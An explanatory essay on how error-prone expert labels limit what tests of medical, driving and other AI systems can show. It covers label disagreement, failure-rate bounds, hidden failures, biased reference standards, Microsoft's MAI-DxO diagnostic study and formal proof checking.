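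A model's errors on contested cases also shouldn't be excused as ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used a leave-one-out comparison and found that language models disagreed with people mostly on the texts that divided people, and that different models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions, rather than from errors specific to the models. But the same pattern would appear if the texts had right answers that were hard to find, because both people and models would make more mistakes on them.

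High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label. When all the labellers make the same mistake, scoring labels by agreement puts the wrong label among the most trusted.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

A developer can instead keep every expert's opinion and let the disagreement affect the score, without having to decide whether each case has a single right label. Stutz and colleagues developed a method for skin photographs where each dermatologist ranks possible conditions, sometimes with ties.

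In one example, six dermatologists disagreed about a possible melanoma. The usual procedure turns each dermatologist's ranked list of possible conditions into weights. First place gets 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3, and tied conditions split the weight for their place equally. One dermatologist put haemangioma, a cluster of blood vessels, first and melanoma in a three-way tie for second, so haemangioma gets 1 and melanoma 1/6. Adding up the weights from all six lists and dividing by the total gives haemangioma 33% and melanoma 27%, with six other conditions sharing the rest.

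Standard scoring then counts the leading condition, haemangioma, as the correct answer. A model that predicts melanoma is marked wrong, although the two conditions are only six points apart in the dermatologists' lists.

Stutz and colleagues treat these percentages as a rough estimate and randomly draw many alternative sets of percentages around it. The simpler version of their method draws them from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The developer chooses a reliability setting, which works like the number of experts behind the estimate. A higher setting keeps the draws closer to the original percentages. At a setting of 6, melanoma ranks above haemangioma in about 42% of draws. This falls to about 22% at 100 and 1% at 1,000.

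In each draw, the condition with the highest percentage becomes the label, and the developer scores the model against it. Repeating this across the test set produces many accuracy figures. Their average is the *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*, and their range shows how much the score depends on uncertain labels. For each case, *annotation certainty* is the share of draws that produce the most common label. If a developer can't justify one reliability setting, Stutz and colleagues advise reporting results for several.

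Stutz and colleagues also tried the Plackett–Luce model, a more realistic model of how doctors make such lists. It assumes that a dermatologist names conditions one after another without repeating any, and that more probable conditions tend to come earlier. This avoids the fixed weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which the researchers consider fairly arbitrary.

Applying the framework to an existing skin classification test showed that most cases had considerable uncertainty in their labels. Standard scoring could overestimate performance by several percentage points, and some results depended heavily on one reader's opinion. The uncertainty can also affect how urgent a case appears. Haemangioma counts as medium risk in this dataset and melanoma as high risk, so the growth's risk category can change from one draw to the next.

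But the adjusted score isn't necessarily closer to true accuracy. Suppose three of five radiologists correctly say that a patient has cancer. At a reliability setting of 5, "cancer" is the top label in 69% of draws, so a flawless model gets only 0.69 of a point for the correct answer. Adjusted accuracy estimates how well a model would match labels drawn based on the experts' opinions, which could be well below how often the model is right.

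The method also assumes that the experts' opinions are independent once the underlying probabilities are fixed. It infers those probabilities from the opinions without using the photograph. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't easily tell a clear photograph from an ambiguous one on which the dermatologists happened to agree.

Keeping the spread of opinion is especially useful when a model gives a *prediction set*, a short list of possible answers instead of one. For the growth above, standard scoring counts a set containing only haemangioma as completely correct, and adding melanoma gains nothing. By the dermatologists' combined percentages, haemangioma alone covers 33% of the probability, and adding melanoma raises this to 60%. Developers often adjust prediction sets to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. If they use majority labels for this, the 90% is how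 often the set contains the majority's answer, which may not be the patient's condition.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more cases and more raters per case. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that capturing the full variation in opinion requires more raters per case. It also found that about 1,000 annotations in total can give highly repeatable results if the split between cases and raters suits the metric, for example 100 cases with ten raters each instead of 1,000 cases with one. With the wrong split, even a larger budget can lead to unreliable conclusions.

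### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a patient has a tumour behind the heart, and most of the five radiologists who labelled the X-ray missed it. One model detects the tumour and another misses it. The table shows how each method treats the two models, with the reliability setting at 5 for the method that keeps the spread of opinion.

| Radiologists who missed the tumour | Scoring by level of agreement | Credit for detecting it, keeping the spread | Credit for missing it, keeping the spread |
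|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Detection counts as an error in the least trusted group | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 5 | Detection counts as an error in the middle group | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 of 5 | Detection counts as an error in the most trusted group | 0 | 1 |

When the vote is close, both methods reduce the effect of the wrong label. Scoring by level of agreement shows the reader that the case should not carry much weight. Keeping the spread gives the correct model some credit, though the model that missed the tumour gets more than twice as much. As more radiologists miss the tumour, both methods treat the wrong label as more reliable. If all five miss it, the simpler version of the second method can never draw "cancer" as the label, because it gives zero probability to any answer that nobody proposed.

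Large majorities of experts can be wrong about real patients. In the study by Huh and colleagues, panels of nine radiologists were wrong about roughly a third of the lung cancers that pathologists had confirmed.

A disagreement with the original label is harder to interpret when that label also comes from an expert's judgement. For *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six skin pathologists independently reviewed 73 cases that were either squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, or a common wart. They were unanimous on 43 cases and split 3–3 on five, which have no majority label. In four other cases, most of them chose "wart" although the original label was "carcinoma". A model that labelled all four "carcinoma" would be marked wrong on each when scored against the majority, whether it had found four cancers that most of the pathologists missed or raised four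 false alarms. The votes are the same either way, so they can't show whether the model is more accurate than the pathologists.

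## The smallest failure rate that fallible labels can verify

Experts often mislabel a few per cent of cases, while developers of medical and driving systems may want to claim failure rates hundreds or thousands of times lower. The easiest way to see what such a claim requires is to assume at first that the labels are never wrong, then add the errors back.

### No failures in n cases

A system with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n independent test cases. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the system passes every case, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, and a claim of fewer than one in a million needs about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

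Epidemiologists use the same rule to show that an infection is rare. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* covers 1,248 animal samples from Thailand. If none tests positive, the rule puts prevalence below about 0.24%.

The cases have to be independent. Consecutive frames from a car's camera show almost the same scene, so 30,000 frames from a few drives provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate scenes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) points out that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause consecutive mistakes.

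### False alarms

Experts sometimes label a correct answer as a failure. Suppose they do this in 1% of cases, and the system really fails once in 10,000. In 10,000 cases, the developer sees about 101 apparent failures, of which only one is real. The measured failure rate is about 1%, as it would be for a flawless system.

The developer could try to subtract the expected false alarms, as the Rogan-Gladen correction does. Rearranged for this case, that correction gives

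expected apparent failures = n × [a + (1 − m − a) × p]

Here a is the share of correct answers that the labels mark as failures, and m is the share of real failures that they mark as correct.

Suppose a is 1%, m is zero and the developer wants to verify a limit of one failure in 10,000. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper about showing that a parasitic disease has almost disappeared, describes how to set the pass mark for such a test. By its method, a test of 30,000 cases supports the claim at 95% confidence only if it finds at most about 275 apparent failures. A flawless system would average 300, so it would pass only about 8% of the time. For it to have even a 50% chance of passing, the test would need about 2.8 million cases, roughly 90 times as many as the rule of three requires with perfect labels. The developer would also have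 to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because mistaking 1.00% for 1.01% is an error as large as the failure rate being verified.

It is usually better to re-examine every apparent failure with more time or better information. In a test of 30,000 cases, that means re-examining about 300. If they all turn out to be label errors, the bound returns to 3/n, provided the labels hid no real failures. Reviewers have to be careful, because any real failure they wrongly dismiss would go uncounted.

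### Hidden failures

If the labels conceal a share m of real failures, a system with a failure rate of p appears to fail at a rate of only p × (1 − m). A test with no apparent failures then shows that

p < 3 / (n × (1 − m))

| Share of failures that labels hide (m) | Bound after 30,000 cases without an apparent failure | Cases needed to verify 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
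| 50% | 2 in 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 78% | 4.5 in 10,000 | 135,000 |
| 90% | 10 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100% | none | no number is enough |

The 78% comes from the lung cancer study by Huh and colleagues, in which the AI system missed about nine of the 50 cancers and the majority vote of seven radiologists missed about seven of those nine. If the system's errors had been independent of the vote's, the vote would have hidden only about 32% of the system's misses, and the bound would have risen by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4.5.

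Re-examining apparent failures doesn't lower m, because hidden failures are not among them. A developer who knew m could compensate by testing more cases. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* does something similar for a Covid-19 survey in England. It assumes that home swab tests would detect 65% of infections, and calculates that 476 tests without a positive would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. (The formula above gives just under 1.0%. The survey's figure is close to that from a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.) The survey's planners could account for missed infections because they had an estimate of how well the swabs worked in clinics. A developer rarely has a comparable figure for labels.

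### Why the same labellers cannot reveal the hidden share

Suppose a test of 30,000 cases produces no apparent failures. The system may never have failed, or it may have failed 300 times on cases where the labellers made the same mistake as the system. The results would be the same either way. Asking the labellers to repeat their work would expose occasional slips, but not mistakes they all make consistently.

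The labels' overall error rate does set a limit, because every hidden failure requires a wrong label. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a test with no apparent failures shows that

p < 3/n + e

This bound holds however much the errors overlap, but it never falls below e. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the developer can't verify a failure rate below 1%, no matter how many cases they test, without separate evidence that the labellers and the system rarely fail together.

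A developer could get such evidence by checking a random sample of the apparent successes against a better reference standard. But if one case in 10,000 is a hidden failure, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Showing that hidden failures occur in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with the better reference. A developer who had that many could test the system on them directly, without the original labels.

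Another option is to plant failures, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from a driving system's output, and count how many the reviewers catch. This is cheaper, but the planted failures may be easier to notice than real ones.

Even a good estimate of m can go out of date when the system improves. Suppose a system fails 100 times per million cases and the labels miss 10 of those failures, so m is 10%. If the developer fixes the other 90, the labels miss all 10 that remain, and m rises to 100%. A developer who still used the old estimate could run a very large test, see no failures and claim a failure rate far below the true 10 per million.

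### Why testing could not verify ultra-reliable software

Engineers ran into a similar limit long before modern AI, even in tests where someone could recognise every failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years. The paper also describes a stricter requirement, that a processor for urban trains have a probability of failure below one in a trillion per hour.

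Testing can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They add that someone must also determine whether each answer is right, which often makes a test slower than real operation.

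Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a test. An assessor who starts with no information and sees t hours without a failure should expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. That assessor therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to expect a 50% chance of a billion more. An assessor can claim more than this only by starting with strong confidence in the system, which itself needs evidence.

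One proposed solution was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two given versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the system will look about a thousand times safer than it is.

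Failures were not independent where they were common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that another version is more likely to fail on it too.

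Like two versions of a program, a system and its labellers can fail on the same cases, since faint tumours and half-hidden pedestrians are hard for both. If their failures were independent, a system that fails on one case in 1,000 and labellers who fail on one in 100 would produce a hidden failure in one case in 100,000. Confirming such a low rate would require checking hundreds of thousands of cases against a better reference.

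*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the older argument to self-driving cars and concludes that road tests alone can't convincingly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the procedure for recognising failures is reliable.

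### The oracle problem

In software testing, a *test oracle* is a procedure for deciding whether an output is right. It may be a specification, an older program or a person who inspects the output. The *oracle problem* is the lack of a reliable oracle. As the programmer MacIver (2018) explains, nobody can tell whether software is correct without knowing what it is supposed to do. An expert panel that labels X-rays is a test oracle, and the hidden failures are the wrong outputs that the panel accepts.

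If an assessor doubts the oracle, a good test result can reduce their confidence in the system. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives an example in which an assessor is initially 99.6% sure that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. After the system passes all 17,921 tests, the assessor's confidence drops to 66.8%.

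The assessor had thought that, if the specification was correct, the system would probably fail on about four demands in 10,000, or around seven times in the test. Seeing no failures was surprising. The system may be better than expected, or the oracle may be faulty and pass everything. The assessor had given the second explanation a probability of only 0.6%, but the test result raises it to about 47%. In this example, a faulty oracle is also evidence of an unreliable system, because it usually goes with a faulty specification, and the assessor expects a system built to such a specification to fail often.

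Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce this effect, and they don't say how often it occurs with real experts. They also assumed that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, whereas most labellers catch at least some failures. But their reasoning is relevant to AI tests, because a developer who expected a few failures and finds none in the labels has reason to check the labels.

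### Missing objects in driving data

Developers usually test the part of a driving system that recognises objects by comparing the boxes it draws around objects in camera images with boxes drawn by annotators. If an annotator and the system both miss the same pedestrian, the system has a hidden failure. If the system correctly detects a pedestrian the annotator missed, the detection counts as a false alarm.

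Annotators leave out many objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public image collections, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object they could find over three rounds, seeing the earlier marks each time. Other people then drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people judged what each object was. Experts reviewed a sample of images from each collection for objects still missing.

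| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects still missing after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% |

The 41.5% makes the original KITTI labels look more careless than they are, partly because Penquitt and colleagues also counted objects in regions that KITTI's creators had marked "don't care", meaning that tests should ignore them. Most of the omitted objects are also small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with at least 80% confidence, the missing boxes amount to only 2.4% of the original number of boxes in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Misplaced boxes amount to another 5.5% and 2.1%, respectively.

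Misplaced boxes matter because a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the annotator's box enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around a pedestrian 10 pixels wide, and the annotator's box is four pixels too far to one side. The overlap is 6/14, or 43%. A common threshold is 50%, so the correct detection is counted as both a false alarm and a miss. For a nearby pedestrian 100 pixels wide, the same four-pixel shift would leave an overlap of 92%. Penquitt and colleagues' count shows only where the new boxes differ from the old ones. They didn't collect enough boxes per object to measure how much annotators disagree about boundaries in general.

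New labels changed the detectors' scores considerably. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues averaged it over several overlap thresholds.

| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
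| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the four collections. KITTI is an exception, because Grounding DINO rises from fourth place to first. Grounding DINO is a general-purpose detector that looks for whatever objects a user names, while the other three in the table had trained on the original labels. Those three had probably learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's annotators, so part of their drop of 39 to 51 points reflects a new convention about what to label rather than mistakes in the old labels.

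Even after relabelling, Cityscapes lacks labels for 3.8% of visible objects. A detector that found every labelled object could have missed all the unlabelled ones, so these labels alone can't verify a miss rate below 3.8%. The true share of unlabelled objects may be higher, because only one expert reviewed each image and could have overlooked some too. A detector's miss rate per image can be much higher than the crash rate a regulator would accept, though, because a car's cameras capture most objects in many successive images and the car may have other sensors.

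Checking the labels again helps, but a second check can miss the same error as the first. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports label errors in 32 of 46 driving scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In a separate internal dataset, the paper's software found an unlabelled motorcycle close to the vehicle after an internal audit had missed it.

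Software also has trouble finding such errors efficiently. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods that compare a detector's output with the labels. Reviewing every detection without a matching label would uncover nearly all the known errors in KITTI and Cityscapes, but fewer than 2% of those detections point to a label error. The best method for prioritising them found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes, and many of its suggestions were still wrong. Earlier studies had reported better results, mostly on errors that the researchers had planted. This difference is a reason to be cautious about estimating m from planted failures.

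### What current rules ask of labels

None of the main rules and guidance documents for these systems sets a numerical limit on label error. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which covers data for high-risk AI systems, comes closest to setting a standard. It requires training, validation and test data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the intended purpose. It also requires developers to manage annotation and labelling properly. It doesn't specify how many errors are too many or how to count them.

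Article 10 doesn't apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the data requirements unchanged. The date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2028. Cars and aircraft have their own EU laws, so Article 10 doesn't apply to them directly, but the Act requires the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment as mostly cosmetic and says it only bought time.

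In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the US FDA asks manufacturers how uncertain their reference standard is but doesn't set a maximum error rate. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, dataset errors count as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour, and developers are asked to set requirements for their data and check that the data meet them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, similarly has applicants define their own data quality requirements and then verify that the labels meet them.

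Safety standards set numerical targets for how often a system may fail, and some acknowledge that testing can't always confirm that a system meets them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

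The tolerable label error depends on the claim being tested, so a single limit for all systems would make little sense. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, about 600 cases without an apparent failure are enough to verify a failure rate below 1%, even if the system repeats all the labellers' mistakes. The same labels can't verify a rate of one in 10,000 without evidence about how often the system and the labellers fail on the same cases.

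## Outcomes, measurements and proofs in place of expert opinion

If a system and its labellers miss the same tumours, more labels from the same people won't reveal them. A developer needs a reference standard based on different information, such as a biopsy, a scan from a year later or a record of what happened to the patient. None of these requires another reading of the original image, but each still depends on some other judgement.

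| Reference | What it adds | Human judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Tissue that the image doesn't show | Where to put the needle and how to read the slide |
| Later scan | Time for a tumour to grow | How long to wait and how to read the new scan |
| Physical measurement | A number from an instrument | What to measure and which values are abnormal |
| Patient outcome | An event, or the patient's own report | Which events to count and over what period |
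| Computer-checked proof | A check of every step in an argument | Whether the proof is about the right statement |

### Different information, different mistakes

Subtil and colleagues note that biopsies and autopsies can be wrong, and that pathologists often disagree about atypia. But pathologists misread slides because of how the cells look, whereas a model that reads chest X-rays can miss a tumour because a rib hides it. The two should therefore make mistakes on different patients, which makes the Rogan-Gladen correction more likely to work.

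A later scan adds information by showing how a shadow has changed. A shadow that doubles in size within months is more likely to be a tumour than one that hasn't changed in two years. If the second scan comes too soon, slow-growing tumours are counted as healthy tissue. If it comes too late, it may show tumours that didn't exist when the model read the first image.

Instruments can replace human judgment for some physical measurements. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a pedestrian more precisely than an annotator can judge it from a photograph, although someone must still decide which reflected points belong to the pedestrian.

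Outcomes also differ from expert labels because they depend partly on events after the prediction. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis* (Furlan, 2026) reports on 266 patients who went to hospital after fainting. Two experienced investigators independently judged from emergency department reports whether each faint had a cardiovascular cause, and the study also recorded adverse events over the next 30 days. The models' answers had a Matthews correlation of 0.57 with the experts' labels and 0.43 with the adverse events. The experts and the models both worked from hospital records, so they could make some of the same mistakes, and no record fully determines what will happen to a patient in the next month. The higher correlation with the labels therefore doesn't show that the models are better at diagnosis than at prediction.

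Treatment can also change the outcome. If a doctor responds to a correct warning by fitting a pacemaker, the patient may never collapse, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

### A model trained on knee pain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades might miss a cause of pain inside the knee. Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2021 by training a model on patients' reported pain.

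The researchers used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the knee X-rays for the experiment with Hungarian students. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how they trained a neural network to predict a patient's score on a knee pain questionnaire from an X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and evaluated it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people. Training also included 19 features that radiologists look for, so the network still relied partly on expert labels.

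The researchers measured the difference in average pain between racial groups, then checked how much of it remained between people with the same severity score. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this gap, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If the gap were 10 points, 9.1 points would remain between patients with the same grade, and 5.7 between patients with the same prediction. The network also predicted patients' pain 61% better than the standard measures, according to *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods for studying pain.

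Testing against radiologists' labels could not have revealed this. A model that copied their grades perfectly would explain the same 9% of the gap as the grades themselves. If a model responded to a painful feature that the grading scale ignores, the test would count its answers as errors. A larger panel of radiologists wouldn't help, because they would all use the same scale.

Pain scores are also imperfect, because two people with the same damage may rate their pain differently. Neural networks can often infer a patient's race from an X-ray, so a network could explain part of the gap by predicting more pain for one group without finding anything wrong in the knee. Comparing the two knees of the same patient would be a good check, because the patient's race and rating habits are the same for both. Causes outside the knee may also matter, since 57% of the gap is still unexplained.

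### Only suspected patients get the biopsy

Doctors don't biopsy people who seem healthy, so biopsy results exist mainly for patients a doctor already suspected of having the disease. This selection distorts a test of an AI system even if every biopsy result is right.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have cancer. Their doctors suspect cancer in 160 patients, 70 who have it and 90 who don't, and only those 160 get a biopsy. A model reads all 1,000 X-rays and flags 80 of the patients with cancer, 63 whom the doctors suspected and 17 whom they didn't. It also flags 45 healthy patients, 27 of whom the doctors had suspected.

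| | True value | Patients with a biopsy only | Everyone else counted as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Model's specificity | 95% | 70% | 93.3% |
| Doctors' sensitivity | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Doctors' specificity | 90% | 0% | 90.3% |

The doctors appear to find every cancer because the 30 patients whose cancer they missed never had a biopsy. The model appears to find fewer cancers than the doctors, although it actually finds ten more. If the hospital's records treat everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the 17 cancers that only the model found count as false alarms, and the 13 that both missed count as correct answers.

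To remove this bias, researchers have to check some of the patients nobody suspected of having cancer. Biopsies on a random tenth of the other 840 patients would find about three cancers, of which the model would have flagged about two. But three cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and doctors could hardly justify taking lung tissue from 81 healthy people to find them. Following those patients for a year or two is more realistic, though this may still miss slow-growing cancers.

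Prostate cancer screening is a well-documented case. Punglia and colleagues reported in 2003 that only 705 of 6,691 men screened with the PSA blood test had a biopsy, and a high PSA reading is a common reason for having one. The researchers modelled how each man's chance of a biopsy depended on his PSA result and other recorded facts, then estimated what biopsies of all the men would have shown. For men under 60, this raised the test's AUC from 0.69 to 0.86, so the uncorrected data had greatly understated how well PSA ranked these men by risk. At a threshold of 4.1 nanograms per millilitre, the test would still miss an estimated 82% of cancers in this age group. Both results assume that no unrecorded factor, such as a worry that a patient mentioned and the doctor didn't write down, affected who had a biopsy.

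The most extreme form of selection is to include only patients who have the disease. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of studies on mouth diseases, includes one that used only photographs of 128 confirmed cases of oral lichen planus, an inflammatory condition. A program that answered "oral lichen planus" every time would have scored 100%. ChatGPT-4o recognised 59% of the cases, and 77% after the researchers gave it a description of the disease. Without photographs of other conditions, the test can't show whether the description helped the model recognise the disease or only made it name that disease more often.

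### When the recorded outcome isn't the one that matters

A second fault of outcome labels is that they often measure something easier to count than what the developer cares about. One US algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that the finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

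The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test against recorded costs would have shown no problem. The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with direct signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

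Arrest records can mislead in the same way. Many US states use an algorithm called COMPAS to inform pre-trial decisions, as *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions. Such tools estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, but researchers checking the estimates usually have only records of arrests or convictions. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, people who commit the same offence have different chances of arrest. A model can then predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who is more likely to offend.

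Even a diagnosis in a medical record is a substitute, because it shows when a doctor recognised a disease, not when the disease began. In *Frequency and prognostic outcomes of emergency diagnosis in 13 non-neoplastic conditions* (2026), which used the records of 1.7 million patients in England, more than 30% of those with Parkinson's disease were diagnosed during or soon after emergency hospital care. Many had probably been ill for some time. If a model had detected the disease a year before the diagnosis, and the test data ended before the diagnosis was recorded, the detection would count as a false alarm. The study's main stated limitation is that it assumes the records are accurate.

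### Microsoft's test on published cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science that used the diagnoses in published case reports as its reference. It tested MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors with different roles, who together choose what to ask the patient and which tests to order. The system gave the published diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, and Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists.

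The evidence behind the expected diagnosis varies from case to case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. The patient admitted it, and a blood test showed raised acetone. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. MAI-DxO identified scurvy as a possible cause because the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, then confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

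Because evidence like this doesn't come from the physicians who took the test, a reference based on it can show that a system is better than they are.

But a case like these usually reaches the journal only if someone eventually found a convincing diagnosis. If nobody had measured vitamin C in the patient with scurvy, there would have been no confirmed diagnosis to publish. Also, none of the 304 patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system raises false alarms, and the test would not penalize a system that suggests a rare disease for everyone.

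The simulated patients are also unlikely to contradict the published diagnosis. In the 2025 version, participants got their information from a language model that had the full case file, including the final diagnosis. When someone ordered a test that the article didn't mention, the model invented a result consistent with the rest of the case, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But if the published diagnosis is wrong, the invented results would still tend to support it, and a participant who rightly doubted it would find little evidence against it.

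Matching answers to the reference takes judgement too, since two doctors may describe the same disease in different words. Nori and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model do the matching, using a five-point scale written by physicians. An answer scored 5 if it was clinically identical to the reference or more specific. It scored 4 if it named the core disease but missed a detail that would hardly change treatment, and 3 if it was in the right general category but had an error such as the wrong cause. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

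Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with o3's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict. Their agreement with o3, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for the human participants' answers and 0.70 for the AI system's, probably in part because so many of the system's answers were correct, which raises chance agreement. Five disagreements in 112 are far too few to explain a lead of 47 percentage points. The 83% figure is less certain because it depends on counting answers that miss a detail as correct.

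The study doesn't show whether patients would be better off with the system. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to it, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Unless the researchers also use other means to find out what was wrong with each patient, the comparison will again measure agreement with physicians.

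### Proofs that a computer can check

For some software, a developer can replace testing with a proof. In *formal verification*, someone writes an exact statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and proves that the program meets it. A proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Tests can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, while a valid proof covers every input the specification describes.

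A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program that people have verified separately, so an error is very unlikely to get past it. An AI judge trained on the same data as the system it scores lacks this protection.

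Writing the proof used to be the main obstacle. The software verification company Galois reports in its 2026 article *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of the process. Specification is therefore a larger share of the work left for people.

Suppose a hospital wants software for a painkiller pump. The engineers specify a maximum of 10 milligrams an hour, an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof. If the safe limit for a frail patient is 5 milligrams an hour, the proof is still valid and the pump can still kill the patient. A pump that never delivers painkiller would also meet the specification. The engineers can add a requirement to deliver the prescribed dose, but then they have to define the right dose for an hour in which a doctor changes the prescription. Only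 someone who understands the treatment can judge whether the specification describes a safe pump. The proof also assumes that the motor responds correctly to the program's commands, which the engineers have to confirm by measurement.

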